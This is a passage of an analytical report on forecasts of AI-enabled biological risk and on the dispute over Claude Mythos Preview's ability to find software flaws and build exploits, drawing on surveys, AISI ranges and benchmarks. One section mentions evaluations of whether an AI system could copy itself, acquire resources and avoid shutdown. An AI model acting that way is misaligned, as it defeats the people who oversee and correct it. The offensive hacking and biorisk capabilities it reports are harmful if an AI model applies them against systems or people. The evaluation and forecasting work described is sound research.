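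This arrangement accepts some risk between trials, and it depends on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, as it can when it runs the model on its own servers. A developer can't do this once it publishes a model for anyone to download, so the evidence for such a model has to come before release.

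## Forecasts recorded before a result, and whether the result changed minds

Before they knew the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, 77 people wrote down what they expected it to find. Once a result is public, anyone can claim to have expected it, or to have always thought it had no bearing on the risk. Other people can check these claims against a forecast written beforehand.

### How the procedure works

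The organisers first ask each person for a probability on a large question that divides people and that no single study can answer, such as how likely a human-caused epidemic is in a given year. They then pick a study that will report soon, and each person forecasts its result. Next, each person states how the possible results would change their answer to the large question, a step that public arguments usually skip. When the study is over, the organisers share the result and ask the large question again.

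For a person's forecasts to be consistent, their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). She puts a risk at 20% and the chance of a certain warning sign at 35%. If seeing the sign would raise her estimate to 28%, then not seeing it must lower her estimate to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

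By the same rule, someone who would worry more if a model passed an evaluation must worry at least slightly less if it fails. The reassurance may be tiny if they thought a pass very unlikely, but it can't be zero unless they were certain the model would fail.

### What people expected of the laboratory trial

In August 2025, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to collect and improve forecasts. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The main question was what share of novices would finish all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a post by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the results.

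| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Some of the forecasts for the internet-only group may have been right. With 76 people in that group, a true success rate of 12% would still produce five or fewer finishers about 9% of the time. The virologists' forecast of 30% is much too high for chance to explain the difference. The forecasts for the AI group fit the result less well. If the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer of the 77 people would have finished less than 1% of the time, and the other groups had predicted even higher rates.

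The trial is a weaker check on how much people expected AI to help. For the whole sample, the median forecast with AI is 2.25 times the median without it. The ratio is 2 for superforecasters and about 1.3 for virologists. The trial was too small to rule out any of these ratios, so forecasters whose view of the risk depended mostly on the ratio could reasonably keep most of that view after learning the result.

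Surprisingly, the virologists did worst, although they know the work best. People who have carried out a procedure for years may misjudge how hard it is for a beginner. But the evidence that superforecasters are better at this is thin. Parry and colleagues tested differences between the groups and found none that were statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters to see how stable the ranking was, superforecasters came lowest, biosecurity experts next and virologists highest in just over 75% of the samples. All the forecasts also concerned one trial, so a group that happened to forecast low would look skilled on every question about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a broader test, with 38 questions on several subjects, in which superforecasters and experts did about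 equally well overall.

The trial did help with one factual dispute, which was over how well novices perform without AI. The post published by METR describes this as previously a major point of disagreement, and the forecasts support that description, since the virologists' median forecast was almost four times the superforecasters'. People arguing over whether the next trial shows a large uplift or none can now start from a measured baseline.

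### How far the result moved them

The large question in the survey was the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. It covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

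Both medians describe the 65 people who answered twice, so the comparison is fair. For all 77 people, the main text of the post gives the first median as 0.3%, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2%. If the footnote is right, a reader who compared all 77 before the result with the 65 afterwards would see no change. The post's summary also states that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but the share who did was 40%.

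Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The least surprised people therefore revised about as often as everyone else, which is a little odd if surprise at the trial was the main cause of the revisions. Respondents may also have reacted to new models or other news during the three months that had passed. A comparison group that answered twice without hearing the result would have shown how much estimates change anyway.

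Most respondents thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly related to being able to build an influenza virus. After the result, they cut their forecasts of novices' ability to build one by much more than they cut their forecasts of an outbreak, which fell only modestly. Someone could accept the trial completely and still think that it concerns a small part of the total risk, because an outbreak can also start with trained people or an accident, and a large one in 2028 would involve models three years newer than those in the trial.

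The survey recorded how people expected to react to different results, so the institute could compare what each person predicted with what they later did. The post doesn't report that comparison. It gives group medians for the revisions, which can't show whether the people who had said they would revise were the ones who did.

The survey also asked about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Assuming 5% of people finished with the internet alone, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.3% if 5% also finished with AI, 0.7% if 25% did (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3% if half did. Respondents thought the two higher results unlikely. After seeing the 2025 result, their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Because they have recorded which results would surprise them and roughly how much those results should raise their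 estimates of risk, such a result will be harder to explain away if it happens.

### What the narrower spread shows

On the first survey, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues report a substantially narrower range on the second survey, which asked about the hypothetical repeats. They suggest that respondents agreed more because they had seen the trial's result and other people's forecasts.

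Respondents saw both the result and the other forecasts, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The result was evidence about novices. The other forecasts may have been evidence too, since a person who learns that 76 others gave lower estimates has some reason to think they missed something, particularly if those others explain their reasoning. That person may also dislike being the outlier. The range could have narrowed without anyone changing their mind, if the 12 people who dropped out held extreme views.

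The institute could separate these effects by randomly assigning respondents to four groups: one that sees the result, one that sees other people's forecasts, one that sees both and one that sees neither. If the range narrowed only among people who saw other forecasts, the trial would have contributed little to the agreement. With 65 people, though, each group would have only about 16, so the organisers would need a larger panel.

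Agreement also doesn't make an estimate accurate, and for risks this small nobody can check the estimates soon. Suppose one person puts the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.3% and another at 0.1%. A year without an outbreak is 99.7% likely if the first person is right and 99.9% likely if the second is, so one such year only slightly favours the lower estimate. It would take nearly 700 of them in a row to favour it by four to one.

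Another objection to summing up such beliefs in one number is that it can hide how little people know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, so probability is not always the best way to express it. If so, a group could settle on 0.2% while its members remained as unsure as before about what could happen. Asking each person for a range as well as a single estimate would show whether the result had reduced their uncertainty.

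### A forecast whose condition had already come true

An earlier survey by the same institute raises the harder question of whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

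In a Forecasting Research Institute survey on AI and biological risk, most respondents did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the team in April 2025. By their own forecasts of how such a result would change the risk, the experts should have put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at about five times their original estimate.

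The first survey around the laboratory trial took place no earlier than August 2025, and its median respondent still put the risk at about 0.3%. Its question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimates. But the two surveys used different samples, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score, or may have given the test less weight than the earlier group did.

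Another explanation is that people answering a question that starts with "if" imagine more than the event it names. Someone who expects models to match virologists in the 2030s may picture many other advances arriving with them, and give a high estimate for a world that has them all. When a model reached the score in 2025, the other advances had not necessarily arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in their own project. Most of their participants seemed to be estimating what an event would reveal about the world, and few tried to isolate the effect of the event itself.

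Safeguards might also have offset some of the increase. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass refusals, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The best way to choose between these explanations would have been to tell the original 68 people about o3 and ask them again.

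Respondents in the first survey underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how many novices would finish laboratory work with a model's help. People who raise all their forecasts because AI keeps beating benchmarks would have forecast the laboratory trial less accurately. The low forecasts for repeats of that trial could be too low, since they rely heavily on one result from mid-2025 models.

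### Opponents who look for the test together

In the surveys, the researchers chose the study and the respondents reacted to it. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design decisive tests together, according to the definition in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues. Both sides have to agree beforehand on what would count against them, which makes it harder for the loser to dismiss the test as unfair.

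Rosenberg and colleagues tried a version of this on AI risk in April and May 2023. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

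The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts of about an hour each.

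Views hardly moved. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the political and public response to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and regulators were starting to react. The discussions therefore changed views by even less than the medians moved.

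Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. The sides differed because sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

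Much of the gap between the two groups was about timing. The median sceptic put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

The project included only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how a wider group would behave. It was also a hard test of the method, because the participants were arguing about an event up to 77 years away and no study results came out during their discussions. People who disagree about whether novices can assemble DNA have much more evidence to discuss.

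### How to judge whether a crux is worth testing

The project's most reusable product is a method for comparing cruxes before testing them. A dramatic result that almost certainly won't happen makes a poor crux, and so does a likely result that would change nobody's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculate the value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from an answer.

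The calculation starts from a person's uncertainty about the large question. For a probability p, this is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. Let r be the person's present estimate of the risk, c the chance that the crux happens, and r₁ and r₀ the estimates they would hold if it does or doesn't. The value of information is then

H(r) − [c × H(r₁) + (1 − c) × H(r₀)].

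Dividing this by H(r) gives the share of their uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. With Alice's numbers, the share is about 2%, even though the warning sign would raise her estimate from 20% to 28%. Even each participant's best question removed only about 5% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 10% for the median sceptic.

A question can be informative to each side without bringing them closer. The organisers use a second measure, the value of discrimination, for how much two people expect an answer to narrow or widen their disagreement. In their example, Alice puts a risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Their disagreement is about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would settle nearly all of it.

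Few of the real questions came close to that. The table gives median answers for five of them. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not satisfy the averaging rule that applies to one person's estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
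| METR or a similar group finds dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their view of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their view of the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Progress towards technologies that could cause human extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
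| Government requires tests before companies deploy AI models | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Both groups found it highly informative whether people they trusted would change their minds. That is reasonable, because those people would presumably have found new evidence, but nobody can run it as an experiment. This finding also helps explain why other people's forecasts might have mattered so much in the survey around the laboratory trial.

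The evaluation question in the first row was among the best testable questions. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would give the sceptics the kind of real demonstration they wanted before they would believe theoretical arguments. Years of progress without such a finding would somewhat reassure the concerned group.

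Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, since a higher chance would by itself put their present estimate above 0.1%. At the group medians, a positive finding would raise sceptics' estimate tenfold but close less than one percentage point of the gap. The 5% figure therefore understates how much the finding would matter to them.

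Two people may also read the same finding differently. Someone who expects dangerous AI may hear "avoids shutdown" and imagine a system that defeats a government's attempts to turn it off, while someone who doesn't may assume the model met the definition on a technicality. Opponents who want to use an evaluation as a crux need to agree on the tasks, the tools and the pass mark, or they will argue about the result as they did before.

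Neither measure reflects how much harm is at stake. Suppose someone puts the risk of a large outbreak at 0.3% and sees a 10% chance that repeating the laboratory trial would raise their estimate to 0.7%. The repeat would remove only about 1% of their uncertainty. But an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk means at least 400 expected deaths or $4 billion of expected damage in a single year, and the original trial cost $1.9 million. With these invented odds, the repeat looks well worth its cost if a bad result would lead someone to strengthen the safeguards.

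## Claude Mythos Preview: how large was the advance in hacking ability?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected partners. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before other models caught up. Sceptics replied that cheaper models could do much the same. The two sides had not agreed beforehand on any test that would show who was right.

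By June, public evidence had settled about half of the dispute by showing that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. It is still unclear how much better it is at finding the flaws, because nobody seems to have published a test comparing it with earlier models on the same code with the same budget.

### Two claims in one announcement

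A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working attack that uses such a flaw. Anthropic claimed a large advance in both finding flaws and building exploits.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The researchers assigned copies of the model to different files, asked each copy to find a flaw, and had another copy screen the reports. Searching OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

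Their evidence on exploits was more striking. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Another of Anthropic's tests bears on both claims. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the researchers graded the crashes it caused on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, slightly more than twice as many. At the highest level, which means full control of the program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten. The models had equal numbers of runs, but Mythos Preview had a larger budget because each of its runs costs more.

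Outsiders could check little of this in April. Software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest so that attackers could not use them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let people confirm later that it had them at the time. Security experts it hired to review 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to thousands of unreviewed findings. This extrapolation is a bit generous, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 are probably not a random sample.

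### Eight cheaper models and one showcased flaw

The best-known rebuttal came from AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, described giving eight cheaper models the section of the FreeBSD operating system's code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found it. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for AI models.

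The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models explained it fully and another explained it partly, although the prompt pointed them towards its source. Fort also asked the models to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he didn't have them build an exploit. He accepted that Mythos Preview might be far better at building exploits, and based his argument on finding flaws.

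Then a reader gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both versions, and he published the results two days after Anthropic's announcement. According to a commenter's tally in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, the models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one of the six was right in every run.

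Sensitivity is the share of flawed sections that a tool flags, so a tool that flags everything has perfect sensitivity. Specificity is the share of sound sections that a tool leaves alone. In Fort's runs, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 33%.

Low specificity matters more in a real search than in a test on one function, because most code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 sections contain a flaw, and a tool catches all 10.

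| Specificity | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | about 6,660 | 0.15% |
| 90% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | about 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 50% |

Checking the alarms in the first row, at an hour each, would take one engineer more than three years. Most maintainers would prefer a tool that missed four of the ten flaws but had a specificity of 99.9%, because it would produce only about 16 alarms, six of them real. The models Fort tested flagged the repaired code two-thirds as often as the flawed code, so by Bayes' rule an alarm from them multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.5.

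These figures probably make the cheap models look worse than they are. The repaired function still looks much like the flawed one, so it is about the hardest case a tester could choose, and the models may raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Fort replied that a complete system has to filter out such errors. That is fair, but in saying so Fort concedes that "eight out of eight" does not measure how well the models would do in a search.

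### Giving the models more code to search

If the task was too easy because Fort had isolated the relevant code, cheaper models should do worse when they have to find it themselves. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tested this within two weeks. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times per file. By its published tallies, only three of the 80 runs listed the right function first, and none described the flaw completely.

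Results improved sharply when the researchers supplied only the relevant function. Three frontier models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs, though not with every detail required for the top grade. One of the three missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of its runs. Semgrep's results agree fairly well with AISLE's, although Semgrep presented its experiment as a rebuttal. Current models can recognise a simple flaw when shown where it is, but they often miss it in a longer file.

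AISLE answered with a program that works through an entire code base in small pieces. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using very small models, and also found new FreeBSD flaws that the maintainers confirmed. This is a better reply than the original test. But a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their own systems) notes in the review *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the harder OpenBSD flaw.

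In May, David and Gervais (2026) of University College London widened the test to six flaws associated with Mythos Preview. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, they gave three models the right files and the same tools and budget, and let each try each flaw three times. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the target. GPT-5.5 made five of the six successful attempts, and four of the six were on the FreeBSD flaw. No model found the OpenBSD flaw.

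This makes it harder to argue that other models could easily have produced Anthropic's list, but David and Gervais did not test Mythos Preview itself. The models they tested had at most 15 minutes per stage, whereas Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD alone. The label "Claude Opus 4.7" is also doubtful, because the identifier given for that model is Claude Opus 4's, with a date in May 2025. If the identifier is right, the model tested was about a year older than the label suggests.

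### The network-attack range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview's ability to carry out attacks. Its main test was a range, a simulated computer network in which an AI system has to complete a long attack without human help. In the range "The Last Ones", a full attack on a small company network has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

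In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

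AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

A doubling sounds large, but it is compatible with chance. Fisher's exact test shows how surprising the split would be if the two versions were equally good. There were nine successes in 20 attempts. If success had nothing to do with the version, the probability that exactly k of the nine fell to one of them would be

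P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the splits at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.37. The comparison between the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 has the same numbers and so the same p-value. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each model.

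Other results make a real difference much more likely. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. The p-value is about 0.21 when comparing this result with one model that failed all 10 attempts, but about 0.03 when comparing it with two such models combined. The second range is therefore moderate evidence of a real difference.

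ExploitBench gives stronger evidence. It contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and it scores how far a model gets towards a complete attack. The penetration tester's review reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on one or two. Equally capable models would differ by that much less than one time in a thousand. However, all 41 flaws come from one program, so the result shows a large gap on this kind of attack but not how far the gap extends to other kinds.

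### About fifteen benchmarks in one index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the broadest attempt to settle the dispute in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined public scores on about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's ranges, into one index.

Indices of this type usually give each AI model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score is then

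score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting this curve to all the known scores at once puts models on a common scale even if they did not all take the same tests. To express a model's lead in months, one divides its height above the trend line by the number of points the line rises each month.

On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The whole interval for Mythos Preview is above zero, which supports the claim of an unusual advance. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 is weaker because the two intervals overlap. But overlap alone doesn't refute the lead, because both estimates depend on the same trend line and would partly rise and fall together.

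Most of the benchmarks measure attacks, so the 7-month figure is little evidence about flaw-finding. The figure also depends on a few tests. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and two other tests. One of these, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 known flaws, and its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them permit the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score, and found any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

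### How careful readers reached opposite conclusions

Epoch AI traced part of the dispute to the name "Mythos Preview", which covered both an early checkpoint and the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some of the first benchmark results came from the early version, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

Someone who compared AISI's April report on Mythos Preview with its later result for GPT-5.5 would see 3 of 10 for each, and could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was restricting a model no more dangerous than one already on sale. Someone who had read the May report would see 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Each would be right about the version they had in mind, so arguing about how to interpret the scores would not settle their disagreement.

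Saturated benchmarks caused the rest of the confusion that Epoch AI identified. Suppose, on the curve above, that a is 1 and two models have abilities 3 and 5 points above the difficulty of an easy benchmark. They score 95% and 99%, which looks like a tie. On a benchmark 4 points harder, they score 27% and 73%.

This happened to AISI's own collection of shorter hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on computing.

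The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be below 100%. In CyberGym, for example, models must reproduce known flaws from written descriptions, and Epoch AI found about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. It suspected that the problem was larger and that leading models had in effect reached the maximum score.

The penetration tester's review adds that sceptics had relied on benchmarks of general hacking and known flaws, on which GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's claim was about finding and weaponising new flaws. The similar scores are therefore good evidence that the two models had similar general hacking skills, but weak evidence against Anthropic's claim.

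Much of the argument could have been avoided without new experiments if everyone had named the exact checkpoint and stated the highest score a perfect model could get. Showing the wider gap did require a new test, ExploitBench, because scores on the older tests were already too close to the maximum.

### Why flaw-finding stayed unresolved

After Anthropic's partners got the model, the number of serious flaws on record rose sharply. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But the partners had up to $100 million in free credits to search with, and a large increase in searching would reveal more flaws even with an older model.

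Partners' own reports have the same problem. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The reports also come from organisations that received the model free, so Epoch AI does not treat them as neutral.

The strongest evidence of a real advance comes from Firefox. Its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, and according to the penetration tester's review, Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Opus 4.6 had already searched Firefox and found 112 confirmed flaws, so Mythos Preview did not find so many simply because it was the first to look. But without knowing how much each search cost, nobody can tell how many of the 271 a second search with Opus 4.6 would have found.

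By contrast, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws there. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the new model searched better than those tools, although he conceded that they may have had easier flaws to find.

His result is evidence that the model added little to a well-checked program, but it shows little about the model's ability, because earlier tools had already searched curl. Suppose curl had contained 20 flaws and those tools had found 15. A model able to find 18 of the 20, including those 15, would have only three left to report. A model able to find only the same 15 would report none, even though it could find most of the flaws.

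When a program has almost no flaws left, most alarms will be false even if the model rarely flags sound code, so four false reports out of five is not necessarily a poor result. Curl's maintainers commented that there were few false alarms, and Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, had a similar impression. Epoch AI suggests that the model's skill at building exploits helps reduce false alarms, since a flaw it has managed to exploit is probably real. If so, the advance in building attacks improved flaw-finding indirectly, by saving people the work of checking false reports.

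AISLE still denies that Mythos Preview has any significant lead in finding flaws. It counted the FreeBSD security advisories from around April and credited itself with three, the same number as Anthropic. It also advertises six curl flaws that it found after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. In a reply to critics, Fort pointed to a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, on which his company leads Anthropic in four of eight categories. These counts show that a company can find serious flaws with cheaper models, but not which model is better, because they depend on how hard each company looked and how quickly it disclosed what it found. In April, Anthropic had disclosed almost none of its findings.

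### What a comparison at equal cost would settle

AISLE argues that many cheap searches can beat a few expensive ones. Whether they do depends on how hard the flaw is to find.

Suppose an expensive model finds a flaw 20% of the time at $20 per run, and a cheap one finds it 2% of the time at $1 per run. With $100, the expensive model gets five runs and, if the runs are independent, a 67% chance of finding the flaw at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The cheap model gets 100 runs and an 87% chance. But if the flaw is subtle and the cheap model's chance is 0.1% per run, its chance of finding the flaw in 100 runs is less than 10%.

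The cost of checking the reports can reverse the result again. If each run also produces one false alarm, and checking each alarm takes $50 of an engineer's time, the cheap search costs $5,100 in all and the expensive one $350. A fair comparison therefore has to give each model the same total budget, including the cost of human review. It should also repeat each search several times and use code whose flaws are not public, so that no model can have memorised them.

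If Mythos Preview found many more confirmed flaws than its rivals under those conditions, AISLE's main claim would be wrong. If it found about the same number, spending would explain most of the increase in reported flaws, and the model's skill at building attacks would be a better reason to restrict it than its skill at finding flaws. It might also find fewer flaws overall but more of the subtle ones, so the comparison would have to report results by difficulty as well as in total.

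### Comparisons since June

No published test since June quite meets that description. The closest one that includes Mythos is Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), from August. It used four code bases in which people had confirmed 144 examples of one type of flaw, a failure to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, and ranked 15th of 17 set-ups. It ranked fifth on precision, the share of reports that are correct, with 80.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same precision and found 23.5% of the flaws.

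This counts against the idea that Mythos is better at finding every kind of flaw. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once. The software around a model, often called a harness, can greatly affect its results. In the same project, another model found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst. Semgrep also used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws, and had no cost figure for Mythos. By August, "Mythos" could mean Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and Semgrep did not specify which it had used.

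An October study has the better design but does not include Mythos. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), of the investment firm Georgian, ran each of 24 combinations of model and software twice on a real program whose flaws were not public at the time. After checking the reports, they counted 265 distinct security flaws. The table shows some of their results.

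| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | False or unresolved reports | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Some cheap models matched or beat much more expensive ones, as AISLE would predict. But a low cost per flaw doesn't mean a model would find as many flaws as an expensive one on the same budget. Gemma's flaws cost a cent each, yet running it a hundred times would mostly find the same ones again. Even the most productive set-up found only 60.4% of the 265 flaws in two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. A single search with a single model, like the one on curl, can therefore miss many flaws.

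The study also tests AISLE's slogan that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". With better instructions, GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, found 71.5 flaws instead of 30.5, although its rate of false reports doubled. GPT-5.5 improved only from 80 to 86.5. *Code-Augur* (2026) similarly reports that its system found more flaws on average with an open-weight DeepSeek model than two other systems found with Claude. So a good system can make up for some of a model's weakness, but not all of it. The small Gemma model averaged at most 25.5 flaws under any of the set-ups that Galea Curmi and Wilde tried, less than a third of what GPT-5.5 found with the most basic prompt.

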